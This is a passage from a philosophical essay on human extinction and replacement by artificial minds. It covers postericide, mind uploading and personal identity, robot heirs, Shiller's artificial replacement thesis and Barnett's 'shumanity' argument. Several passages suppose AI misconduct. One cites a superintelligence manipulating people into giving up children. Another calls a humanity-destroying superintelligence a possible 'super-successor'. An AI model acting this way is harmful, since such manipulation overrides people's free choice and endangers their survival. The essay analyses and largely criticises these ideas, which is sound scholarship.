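One reader of the proposal suggested adding an offence like manslaughter for people who take a high risk of destroying humanity, but saw no hope of it until states had criminalised a nuclear first strike. McKinnon had already proposed a similar offence, "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction, in her sense, when some process is under way that would end the species if it continued. A small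 population could therefore be safe if a benign artificial intelligence helped it to reproduce reliably. As with drunk driving, creating the danger is the offence, whether or not disaster follows. The directors who accepted a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone could therefore be guilty even if their machine turned out to be harmless.

McKinnon bases the crime of postericide on the security of actual people, now and in the future, which includes being able to count on food and safety tomorrow as well as today. She does not base it on what the universe would lose if humanity ended, such as future discoveries, because she doubts that international criminal law can stretch that far. A flourishing successor would not make up for people's loss of security, since it would do nothing for those in danger. The virus and the drug in the water would probably both be postericide, but the free decision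 to stop having children would not, because it wrongs nobody.

In the philosopher Larry May's theory of international crime, a crime harms humanity as a whole only if the perpetrators target people as members of some smaller group, such as a religion. This is a difficulty for McKinnon, because postericide, the new crime she proposes, endangers people simply as human beings. She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that widespread or systematic violations of basic rights are enough. Existing law supports her, since the victims of extermination can be any civilians. She concedes that a new crime might weaken an already fragile legal system, or lead powerful people to hide dangerous work.

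Governments are negotiating a more modest treaty on crimes against humanity. Wetzel (2026) points out in *In Ergänzung zu Rom* that genocide, torture and slavery have their own treaties, but no treaty deals comprehensively with crimes against humanity. The UN General Assembly decided in December 2024 to negotiate one, and more than 80 states spoke in a debate on it in October 2026. The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists more than 60 submissions from governments. Some of the proposals would create a body to monitor compliance, according to *The Collective Dimension of the Obligation to Prevent Crimes against Humanity* (2026). A preparatory committee will meet again in April 2027, before negotiating conferences in 2028 and 2029.

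In FIDH's *Advancing towards a Convention on the prevention and punishment of crimes*, human rights organisations ask that the proposed convention name serious violations of reproductive autonomy. That could strengthen the case against a government that sterilised people by drugging the water. But the draft convention takes its definition of extermination from the Rome Statute. Unless states change that definition, ending all human births by force would still not count as extermination if nobody died.

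## Copying people, or human character, into machines

Extermination requires deaths, which are usually easy to prove, but one way of replacing humanity would leave it unclear whether anyone had died. Suppose clinics scan every living person's brain, destroying it in the process, and a computer then runs a program with the same memories, habits and plans. Eight billion programs report that they fell asleep in a clinic and woke up feeling well, and no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. Whether the clinics killed everyone or moved them into computers depends on what a person is.

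### Eight billion scans

Copying a person into a machine is usually called mind uploading. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three forms. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny robots each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it, until no original neurons remain. In nondestructive uploading, a very fine scanner records everything and leaves the brain intact.

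On a psychological view, a person survives as long as the right sort of psychological continuity does. The clinics have preserved all of it, so everyone has survived. On a biological view, a person survives only if a particular brain or organism does. Every brain is now a stack of frozen slices, so on this view everyone is dead, and the programs are eight billion new people with false beliefs about their past.

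If officials forced people into the clinics, this was extermination on the biological view and mass abduction without any deaths on the psychological view. A court would probably follow the biological view, because doctors and judges generally treat the permanent loss of all brain function as death. The officials could plead that they never meant to kill anyone, but they would have known every physical fact about what the scanner did, so a judge might well treat their belief that people survived it as a mistake about the law. If everybody had volunteered, the biological view would imply that eight billion people had made a fatal mistake, but not that they had been exterminated.

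Both views usually assume that the programs are conscious. If they aren't, Chalmers thinks that arguably nobody has survived. He argues that they would be conscious by imagining a patient whose neurons are replaced, one by one, with chips that do exactly the same job. The patient's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade slowly or stay as it was. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could take the patient from a full mental life to none. If it faded, a patient who had come to see only in black and white would still sort red tomatoes from green ones and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that the patient's consciousness would stay as it was.

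People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare condition, are blind but insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally in every way. Chalmers assumes that a computer can imitate everything relevant that a neuron does. If it can, his argument makes conscious programs plausible.

### The original gets up again

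In the nondestructive version, the scanner leaves a man called Dave unharmed. Chalmers calls the man who gets up from the table BioDave and the program DigiDave. Most people would say BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into him, since the computer does the same thing either way. By this reasoning, the destructive clinics killed everybody they scanned.

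The case is a problem for the psychological view because DigiDave has as many of Dave's memories and intentions as BioDave has. They can't both be Dave, since there are two of them. Parfit's solution to fission was that identity requires continuity without branching, which would mean that neither of them is Dave. Dave would then have ceased to exist in the scanner, even if the scan did his body no harm. Closest-continuer theories avoid this result by identifying Dave with whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if he is still alive and DigiDave if not. These answers are sensible, but they make Dave's survival in the computer depend on whether BioDave is alive.

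The difficulty is worse if the original is killed after the copy starts running. Suppose a technician starts the program, finds an hour later that the scanner has failed to destroy the brain, and prepares a lethal injection. BioDave is awake and asks her to stop. Nearly everyone would call the injection murder, however well DigiDave was doing. A supporter of the psychological view can answer that BioDave has had an hour of experiences that DigiDave lacks, so the injection would end a separate life. But sedated patients often lose the memory of an hour, and nobody thinks that someone has died. Parfit took a bolder view, that dying while a replica lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival.

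If the clinics used only the harmless scanner, hardly anyone would need to settle which theory of identity is correct. The originals would live out their lives, the programs would carry on after them, and even someone who strictly held the biological view would find no victims. *Homo sapiens* would disappear only if the originals also stopped having children. A planner who had both machines would therefore need a reason to choose the destructive one. If the reason was that the originals would be in the way, the programs' survival would do little to excuse that choice.

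Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. A species has more reason to hesitate than one person does. If eight billion people had an operation that killed one patient in ten, 800 million would die, but if they all uploaded because of a theory of identity that had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, either all of them would survive or none would. No one could check afterwards, because the programs would report that they had survived whether or not the people had. A woman of ninety with weeks to live might reasonably take that chance, but it would be reckless to take it on behalf of everyone.

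### Wanting to survive and being able to

People who hope to upload themselves assume that the resulting program would be them and that surviving in this way would be worthwhile. The philosopher Ralph Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that they rely on incompatible views of identity to support these two assumptions.

On the view Weir calls intuitive, identity is all or nothing, and it is a further fact beyond a person's physical and mental features. If surgeons were about to replace half your brain with silicon circuits, you would want to know whether the person who wakes up will be you, and "partly" hardly seems a possible answer. On Parfit's revisionary view, survival consists only of continuities that come in degrees.

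The appeal of uploading depends on the intuitive view. Bostrom has argued that the technology is morally urgent because 150,000 people die every day without it. He also wrote an imaginary letter from a posthuman utopia, signed "Your Possible Future Self". This can only move readers who care whether they themselves will be there. But when transhumanists explain why uploading would work, they rely on the revisionary view. According to a standard FAQ about the movement, it is widely accepted that people survive if their memories, values and other information patterns do, with the right causal links between earlier and later stages.

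Parfit concluded from the case of the divided brain that that kind of survival matters less than people think. He also argued that how much continuity counts as survival is partly up to us, and that nothing momentous can depend on a partly arbitrary decision. Weir therefore calls the usual case for becoming posthuman a "bait-and-switch", because its proponents promise one kind of survival and deliver another.

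One reply keeps the revisionary view but holds that survival matters anyway. Ernest Sosa imagines a man who loves cubes but is indifferent to six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that this is what cubes are, he should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with the example of amethyst, which people once believed could prevent drunkenness. Anyone who prized it for that power would be right to lose interest on learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison is better depends on why people value survival. Some may value it because they believe in something like a soul, but many people who have never believed in souls are just as afraid of dying, which favours Sosa's comparison.

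Mark Johnston accepts that identity is not what matters when a person branches, as when someone is uploaded to two computers, but thinks such bizarre cases should not change how people regard ordinary survival. Weir points out that uploading would make these cases routine. David Lewis proposed that two people share a single body before the branching and that each survives as one of the copies. But if someone later destroys the second computer, one of the two people dies, although a person continuous with him is still running on the first. Lewis conceded that, in such a case, a person can rationally want only that someone continuous with him will exist, not that he himself will.

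A transhumanist could instead accept the intuitive view and try to show that the person moves into the machine. Chalmers offers an argument that might help. It concerns a treatment like the one Schneider imagined, which replaces one per cent of the brain at a time. You survive the first step, because otherwise the ordinary loss of neurons might be killing people unnoticed. Each later step is just like the first, so you survive them all. If you survive the slow version, you should also survive one that takes seconds, or no time at all.

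Weir replies that he could probably survive with a Lego brick in place of one per cent of his brain, but not with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike a brick, a circuit does a neuron's work, but this matters only if doing the same work preserves the person, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Chalmers also expects most people to accept gradual uploads as their old friends and relatives, but they would accept a perfect impostor too. If identity depends on a soul, no instrument could show whether the soul had followed the data. Weir remarks that transhumanists have to rely on technology to get them to the world to come, whereas religious believers can rely on God.

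The remaining option is to stop promising survival and to value the continuities for their own sake. Bostrom has suggested that people might be satisfied if some parts of them survived and flourished. Weir finds the idea of leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity unsettling, and would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. He adds that people who do value continuity should want as much of it as possible, and so should avoid radical enhancement. This is a problem for anyone who wants to become superintelligent, but less of one for uploading, because a faithful program would begin with a person's whole psychology.

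The dilemma weakens the promise of escaping death more than it weakens the case for uploading itself. If Parfit is right that replication is about as good as ordinary survival, a patient has no more to fear from the scanner than from falling asleep. But if survival matters less than people think, every death is a smaller loss, including the deaths that uploading is meant to prevent. Anyone who used this view to excuse uploading clinics would also have to accept that ordinary murder harms its victims less than most people believe.

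### From copying people to copying traits

As of 2026, nobody has uploaded a person or emulated a whole human brain. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simulation based on the diagram reproduced some of the fly's responses to taste. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves.

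Imitating human behaviour is far easier than copying a brain. In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose relying on imitation if humanity faces extinction. They imagine a slow catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that makes the Earth uninhabitable for people. Humanoid robots could survive these conditions and, if people built them in time, could inherit human knowledge, tastes and ways of behaving. A sudden nuclear war would leave only the robots already in storage.

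Lavazza and Vilaça argue that humans collectively have intrinsic value. If there is no other intelligent life, our extinction might remove most of the value in the universe, so we should try to rescue some of it. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl plans for a robot companion to study her daughter and take her place if she dies. Some of the robots they envisage might imitate particular people, learning from recordings of their memories and from their past behavior. Others would be based on nobody in particular, and would combine knowledge of the world and typical human experiences with an average human psychology and a selection of good traits, presumably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for what humans like.

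Someone would have to choose which traits to copy. The robots might copy only the young, or artists, whose inner lives may be especially rich. A population of kind, submissive robots might fare badly, since assertiveness is sometimes useful. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voting could settle such questions in an emergency. They propose that experts, supervised by the whole world community, train a machine-learning algorithm to pick out the best human traits as neutrally as possible. People could vote beforehand on whether to let it decide.

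A vote of that kind would give the choice some legitimacy, but the algorithm would not remove the disagreement. To train it, the experts would need examples of good traits or a way of scoring the results, and people who disagree about whether obedience is a virtue would also disagree about whether to reward it. Once people had chosen a standard, the algorithm might apply it more consistently than a committee would.

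In a commentary, the bioethicist Walter Glannon questioned whether creating such beings could produce value, and whether beings without the freedom to do wrong would be superior to fallible humans. He also thought that an algorithm working with human concepts could not guarantee successors better than humans, and that human standards would not apply to beings of a totally different kind.

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that the robots might not build a good society, even though they would start without some of our inherited selfishness and aggression. The robots would be given some freedom, because they would have to cope with an unpredictable environment. The original article even allows that an energy shortage could make them predatory. As evidence that the robots might not be so different from us, the reply cites a test in which GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, answered a personality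 questionnaire and played games of trust and cooperation much as a random sample of people did. But resembling an average person in such a test is a modest achievement, and it does not show that anything in the machine has a point of view.

### Robots that feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious, and admit that they would preserve only part of what is valuable about human life. They suggest that unconscious robots could still have a value between that of a tool and that of a person, because they might behave morally, sacrifice themselves for one another and add to knowledge. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and steer its evolution towards conscious beings.

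Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that much of value would remain if the machines were not conscious. He asks how many people would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if they wrote a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also notes that psychological continuity does not require an unbroken stream of experience. On the psychological view, then, if an unconscious machine could have beliefs, desires and memories, a person might survive human extinction as a robot that felt nothing. Erler thinks this is coherent but isn't persuaded that it is possible or would be worth much.

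The hope of restarting life is a better reason to build the robots, since conscious beings might eventually benefit. But it is not a reason to make the robots resemble humans, because a vault of frozen cells, maintained by machines that don't imitate anyone, might be enough to restart life.

Erler also worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly, when people could spend the same effort on preventing it. He concedes that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that they regard the robots as an insurance policy, that people can work on prevention at the same time, and that they do not want to hasten extinction. They add that the robots might be hybrids containing lab-grown human brain tissue, which could bring them closer to consciousness.

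The plan is more like a will than an insurance policy, because nobody who paid for the robots would be alive to benefit from them. People have good reasons to make wills, and few take less care of their health because they have one. But a government that had spent heavily on the robots might be tempted to give up on the living too soon, especially if the last survivors and the robots needed the same power stations.

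### Whether humanity would survive in its heirs

On a wide definition, humanity could outlast the catastrophe. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent to which humans give rise. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects such definitions, although she agrees that humanity is more than a collection of human bodies. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but there would be no more science, art or complex language, and she thinks humanity would have ended. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would also end if machines replaced humans, even if the machines could do everything that humans can.

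To explain why bodies matter, Finneron-Burns appeals to Williams's idea that humans can properly care about their own kind. It can matter to us who writes the symphonies, even if it may make no difference to the universe. Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, thinks such kinship needs a stronger justification before it can guide policy. He also describes a case that is awkward for biological definitions. The environment deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They may even return to biological bodies later. On a biological view, the change is too great for the original organisms to have survived, but many people would deny that humanity had gone extinct.

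Finneron-Burns's definition has another drawback. She holds that humanity would also have ended in a world where everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny, because nobody there flourishes. On her definition, a dictator who then killed all those people would not be destroying humanity, since it would already have ended, but he would still be exterminating them. A definition of humanity that includes what is valuable about people is therefore a poor guide to who can be a victim of extermination.

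Sauchelli suggests that, on some psychological views, machines with the right kind of conscious and connected mental life could count as "some of us", though he doubts that any present machine qualifies. Even if one did, this would be a surprising use of "us", because being the same sort of thing as a person does not make someone a member of the same group. Williams's aliens could be conscious and have memories, plans and a character that held together over time without becoming part of humanity.

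Lavazza and Vilaça claim only to save part of humanity's value, which is easier to defend than claiming that humanity would survive. A woman who cooks from her grandmother's recipes preserves something her grandmother would have wanted her to keep, but the grandmother is still dead. Erler distinguishes "malignant" extinction, in which people die out, from "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its members live on as posthumans. Uploading could be benign if the psychological view of identity is right. Replacing people with robots that copy human traits but no particular person could not be benign on any theory of identity, because nobody would be continuous with any of the robots.

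These robots are blameless because they do not cause the extinction. The heat or the virus would have killed the same people even if no one had built the robots, and the robots take over a planet that no human can use. Sauchelli imagines a similar case in which superintelligent machines try and fail to save humans from an environmental disaster, then succeed them without having killed anyone.

At one point, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity could be a kind of "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what humans had been and done. Erler thinks that a machine built purely as a tool would be unlikely to have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. He also points out that if friendly robots could protect themselves against such a machine, they could presumably protect humans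 too. Lavazza and Vilaça compare the machine to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and went on to have both good and bad descendants. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't help their case, because having some good descendants doesn't excuse Cain's murder of his brother.

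## Ending human births in favour of artificial minds

Lavazza and Vilaça want robots ready in case a catastrophe ends humanity. People could also make way for machines deliberately, without killing anyone, by having fewer and fewer children. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

### Shiller's argument

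Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and enjoy mathematical theorems. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than happiness, so people age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Engineers could design creatures that were wise, loyal, good-humoured and always healthy. The second assumption looks weaker, since today's AI systems learn largely from text that people wrote, and that text reflects human failings.

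Shiller then needs a reason to use this power. He starts from his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which few people would reject. It holds that we should not raise our own well-being if doing so lowers that of future generations by far more, even if our choice also affects who will exist. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. A generation that keeps burning coal changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who later suffer in the heat would not have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, burning the coal has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think burning it would be wrong.

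Under the Future Beneficence Principle, we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future generations much better off, even if it changes who those generations are. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the ban on harming future generations should accept this principle too, because it is hard to justify treating the two principles differently.

Shiller distrusts the objection that doing harm is worse than failing to help, and thinks it gets its appeal from the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, which neither principle mentions. A choice that determines who exists does not raise or lower anybody's well-being, but produces one population instead of another. So if someone objects that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it, the rule against lowering it can only mean a rule against choosing the worse-off population, which amounts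 to a rule in favour of the better-off one. Shiller adds that most large policies do some harm in the far future, so if benefits could not make up for harms, we might have to reject policies that do far more good than harm.

A critic could still say that we have a duty not to divert history towards a worse future, but no duty to divert it towards a better one. Shiller replies that history may have no default course, because the future depends so heavily on what we choose. This reply is less convincing for replacement than for most policies, because people will go on having human children unless somebody persuades them to stop.

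The rest of the argument is that the land, energy and effort that sustain human lives could sustain better artificial ones. Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis therefore holds that once we can design creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them our resources. Like Rueda, he draws on Savulescu's principle about choosing the child with the best prospects, but he gives more weight to the generations after the first, because a lasting utopia would keep adding to the benefit. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

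Shiller proposes that humanity could end without force or suicide, either through generational replacement or by shrinking with each generation until nobody was left. Nobody would be barred from having children, and he leaves open whether having them would be wrong. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely or in despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

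Shiller's argument doesn't require humanity to survive in its successor. It would work equally well for creatures that had never heard of human beings, provided their lives were good enough. He therefore doesn't need the identity analogy, and its difficulties don't count against him. His proposal is peaceful because everyone alive would live out their life, not because anyone would turn into something else.

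### Three objections and a missing one

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes lives better, since a life in which we got everything we wanted might be happy but meaningless. He agrees that obstacles can be good for people, but thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some limits would benefit the artificial creatures, their designers could include them, even a fixed lifespan or bad luck in love.

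Another objection is that we could perfect human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, so building from scratch will probably be simpler than removing faults that depend on many genes and on people's surroundings. He wrote that AI was advancing much faster than cures for our emotional problems, and that is still true. Even perfect humans would need farmland, space and possessions, while machines could perhaps do without most of these.

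The last objection is that we should preserve humans, as we do gorillas and giant pandas, because they add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that designers could produce creatures far more varied than human beings, who mostly share the same psychology and goals. He adds that humans have done enormous damage to natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to add variety. If the species does have value of its own, he suggests keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

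That suggestion in effect gives up on replacement, because *Homo sapiens* is not extinct if a few human villages remain. The argument about resources may support a much smaller human population, but it gives hardly any reason to close villages that use a tiny fraction of the planet and leave the rest to the machines.

Shiller admits that readers may find his conclusion so unacceptable that they reject one of the assumptions behind it. He sees three ways to do this. First, they could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. He calls this reasonable but precarious, since a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt. Second, they could say that human value is irreplaceable, but he can find little that machines would lack except naturalness, and he thinks it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. Third, they could hold that we owe future generations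 very little, which he considers extreme.

Shiller overlooks another possible objection, which is that the sacrifice is not small. He cites James Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002) to show that an earlier end to humanity is not bad in itself. But Lenman also tried to explain why the prospect dismays people. Toby Handfield reports in *A good exit* that Lenman compared it to planning to have children and then discovering that you cannot. For people who have always wanted a family, that is one of the worst disappointments of their lives. The Future Beneficence Principle requires sacrifices only when they are comparatively small, so it gives a couple who never wanted children a better reason to make way for machines than it gives a couple who long for a family.

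### A thousand years or a hundred and twenty

Suppose that every couple has one child, so each generation is half the size of the last, and that a generation lasts 30 years. Counting today's 8.3 billion people as a single generation, the species shrinks as follows:

| Generations from now | Years | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.3 billion |
| 10 | 300 | 8.1 million |
| 18 | 540 | 32,000 |
| 26 | 780 | 124 |
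| 33 | 990 | fewer than 1 |

The end would probably come sooner than the table suggests, because a population needs enough genetic diversity to survive. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) gives estimates of the smallest viable population that range from 150 to 40,000. Women in South Korea were having fewer than one child on average in 2024, so assuming one child per couple is not far-fetched. But such rates would have to last for centuries, all over the world.

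If all births stopped today, the species would last about 120 years, the length of the longest human lives. Primary schools would close within about a dozen years. After about 50 years, hardly any woman would be young enough to bear a child, so people could no longer restart births unless they had stored eggs or embryos. After 80 years, everyone still alive would be at least 80.

The slower route allows roughly another 8.3 billion people to be born. There are always some younger people to look after the old, although each generation has twice as many parents to support as it has workers. The philosopher David Benatar believes that coming into existence is always a harm and prefers humanity to end soon. But he accepts that the last generation might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease its burden could be justified. He calls this phased extinction.

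*The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), an essay in Quillette, objects that Benatar treats these "final people" as a single group, when real people have very unequal access to the necessities of life. This is a fair point about either route. A retired banker in Zurich and a subsistence farmer in Malawi could both agree to have no children, but only the farmer depends on children for food in old age. Shiller's machines could help by growing food and nursing the sick, which would remove much of the practical case for going slowly. But billions of ageing people would then depend entirely on their successors' goodwill.

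### Would such an ending be bad?

Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which members of a species are killed until none remain, from dying-extinction, in which they die as they would have anyway and are not replaced. Torres describes this as roughly the difference between involuntary and voluntary extinction, and reports that Benatar accepts only a dying-extinction that results from people refusing to have children. But extinction without killing can still be involuntary, for example if a government secretly sterilised everyone.

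Philosophers disagree about whether anything bad happens when people choose to end human births. What Torres calls equivalence views hold that human extinction is bad only because of the harm involved in the process of going extinct, such as suffering and early deaths. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought there would be nothing bad about everyone voluntarily deciding not to have children, and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going.

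Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause people suffering or death, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. If ending births did no involuntary harm to anybody living, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it.

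Further-loss views also count what disappears afterwards. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with an individual's celibacy, but wrote that a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars expresses the same concern. Other further-loss views do not depend on adding up happiness. *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important human business unfinished. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, so people who value singing, jokes and family celebrations have reason to regret that these would end.

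On an equivalence view, it makes little difference whether humanity has a successor. If people freely stop having children and live out their lives in comfort, nothing bad has happened, whether or not machines replace them. But these views usually don't support Shiller's recommendation either. On Narveson's approach, happy machines that nobody builds lose nothing by not existing, so people who kept having human children would not be failing anyone.

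A view like Sidgwick's changes far more. If the machines are conscious and happier than we are, total happiness rises, and what he called the greatest of crimes could become a duty. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns similarly argues that people who oppose extinction because it would prevent good lives need to explain what would be wrong with it if machines went on to live much better ones. The case for replacement would then depend on whether the machines were conscious. If they weren't, people would have given up the entire future for nothing, and after an abrupt end to births they would have only a few decades to discover the mistake.

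Adding up happiness can also favour the wrong future. In a paper abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, so the utilitarian view cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. By the same reasoning, a planet full of barely contented machines could rank above a smaller number of flourishing people.

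The successor will be much less of a consolation to someone who wants to conserve what already exists. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that such a person would naturally define humanity by mental and physical similarity to people today, so radically alien descendants would not count as its survival. Finneron-Burns goes further, saying that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. The unfinished-business view falls somewhere in between, because machines might complete our physics but could not achieve peace among human beings if none were left.

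Benatar would object to the successor for the opposite reason. As Mogensen notes, Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. He and Shiller could both support ending human births, but Benatar would have to oppose building the conscious machines that Shiller wants to take our place.

### Lenman and the childhood of the species

Lenman thinks the date of our extinction matters little because we will go extinct whatever we do. The stars will eventually burn out, so some generation has to be the last and see its projects cut short. That is a misfortune for its members, but Lenman wrote that from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" when it happens.

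He also rejected the idea that humanity might die young. Whether our century is early or late in the history of the species depends on how much longer people survive. He concluded that the "individual human tragedy of dying young has no obvious analogue" unless history has some goal that it would be tragic not to reach. This also counts against the identity analogy. We can call a child immature because we know what an adult is like, but nobody knows what a grown humanity would be like. Supporters of a successor therefore cannot call the present humanity's childhood on the basis of the date alone.

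Lenman's reasoning supports only part of Shiller's case. If it makes no impersonal difference whether human beings last another century or another million years, someone might ask why it should matter whether machines enjoy a utopia for a million years rather than a century. Shiller can reply that he cares mainly about how good later lives are, not how many there are. But he also argues that the case for replacement is stronger if the utopia lasts, and Lenman's reasoning does not support that argument.

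Handfield develops Lenman's idea that extinction is chiefly a misfortune for those who live near the end. In his model, the well-being of each generation is the sum of two parts:

*w* = *p* + *s*

Here *p* stands for the goods that a generation produces for itself, such as pleasure, and *s* for the goods it receives when later generations carry on its projects. Postponing extinction benefits what would have been the last generation by raising its *s*. It also creates a new last generation that suffers the same misfortune, but its members would not otherwise have existed.

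Handfield assumes that no other species will carry on our culture, but his model suggests what would happen if machines did. He thinks cultural continuity matters, not biology. Our lives would gain nothing if unrelated aliens happened to produce the achievements we had hoped for from our descendants. So *s* might stay high if machines learned from the last humans, finished their books and upheld their laws, but it would fall to zero if the machines had no connection with human culture, however brilliant they were.

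Handfield describes a future in which later generations live well but destroy what earlier ones cherished. People would have reasons of their own to prevent that future, even though it would be better from an impartial standpoint. He considers this rather implausible, because human values seldom change so sharply from one generation to the next. The values of engineered minds need not change gradually, so the conflict is much more likely with Shiller's artificial successors than with human descendants.

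### Who would have to agree?

Shiller's plan would not exterminate anyone if people really chose it, but very few dissenters could defeat it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 couples have no children, while the rest have three each, and their descendants do the same. The dissenters begin as 8.3 million people and grow by half in every generation. After 17 generations, or about 500 years, they number more than 8 billion. Torres is right that a population can disappear even if some people still have children, as long as fertility stays below replacement level. But people who want large families make up a growing share of those who remain, so average fertility is unlikely to stay low unless they change their minds.

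A supporter who respected their choice would have to let humanity continue, perhaps in Shiller's small communities. But these communities would not stay small for long if their members had three children each. Somebody would have to enforce a limit on births, so the plan would no longer be free of force. Preventing births by force can be a serious international crime even when it kills nobody.

Even without force, people could be pressured not to have children. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias towards one's own race or sex. If most people came to agree, a couple who wanted a baby would look bigoted. As births fell, maternity wards and schools would close and children would have fewer playmates, so even couples who rejected Shiller's argument might decide against having a child. Machines that used land and energy more efficiently could also outbid families for both.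 If a couple stay childless because they can no longer afford a second bedroom, their decision is weak evidence of whether they want to be replaced.

The successors might apply the pressure themselves. Torres imagines a superintelligent machine with a "superpower" for social manipulation persuading everyone that having children is wrong. An equivalence theorist, Torres writes, would presumably not object if the machine succeeded through genuinely good philosophical arguments and without coercion. But people might be unable to tell good arguments from merely irresistible ones, especially if the machine making them would inherit the planet. They could at least insist on a long delay, and on advice from people and machines with nothing to gain.

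Even a unanimous vote by adults to end human births would leave out the about 2.4 billion people under 18. If births stopped today, they would be the last generation without having had any say in it. They could still refuse once they grew up, as long as they were free to have children. Nobody can consent to ending human births permanently, because the youngest people alive can always decide otherwise.

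The slower plan makes the decision harder to reopen. A woman born into the 25th generation of the halving plan would be one of about 250 people on Earth. She might want a large family, but she would have few possible partners and too few neighbours to run a hospital without the machines. Her ancestors could say that she would never have been born if they had acted differently. But under Shiller's own Future Nonmaleficence Principle, that would not excuse leaving her badly off. She would have a choice only if each earlier generation had left enough people, land and political power to reverse the plan. Supporters who wanted the machines to have those resources would be tempted not to preserve them for her.

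## Artificial minds regarded as humanity's children

Some writers think artificial minds could succeed humanity much as children succeed their parents. Most parents die before their children, who then inherit from them, and nobody calls this extermination. These writers rely on the other half of Minsky's image, the relationship between a parent and a child, rather than claiming that humanity would turn into the machines as a child turns into an adult.

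### Barnett's two groups

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, set out the argument in 2025. He coined the word "shumanity" for all the humans alive now, and used "humanity" for all the humans who could ever exist. He argued that if everyone in shumanity died, it would be a catastrophe by the values of the people now living. But it might not be one by the values of humanity across time, because practically everyone alive today will be gone in about 120 years anyway. Whatever was peculiar to their outlook will go with them, and humanity will continue in people who do not exist yet.

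Barnett then imagined AIs in place of the next generation. Whether the successors are humans or AIs, everyone now living dies, their particular values are lost, and something new carries on some kind of value. He concluded that replacement by AIs would not obviously be much worse than replacement by future humans.

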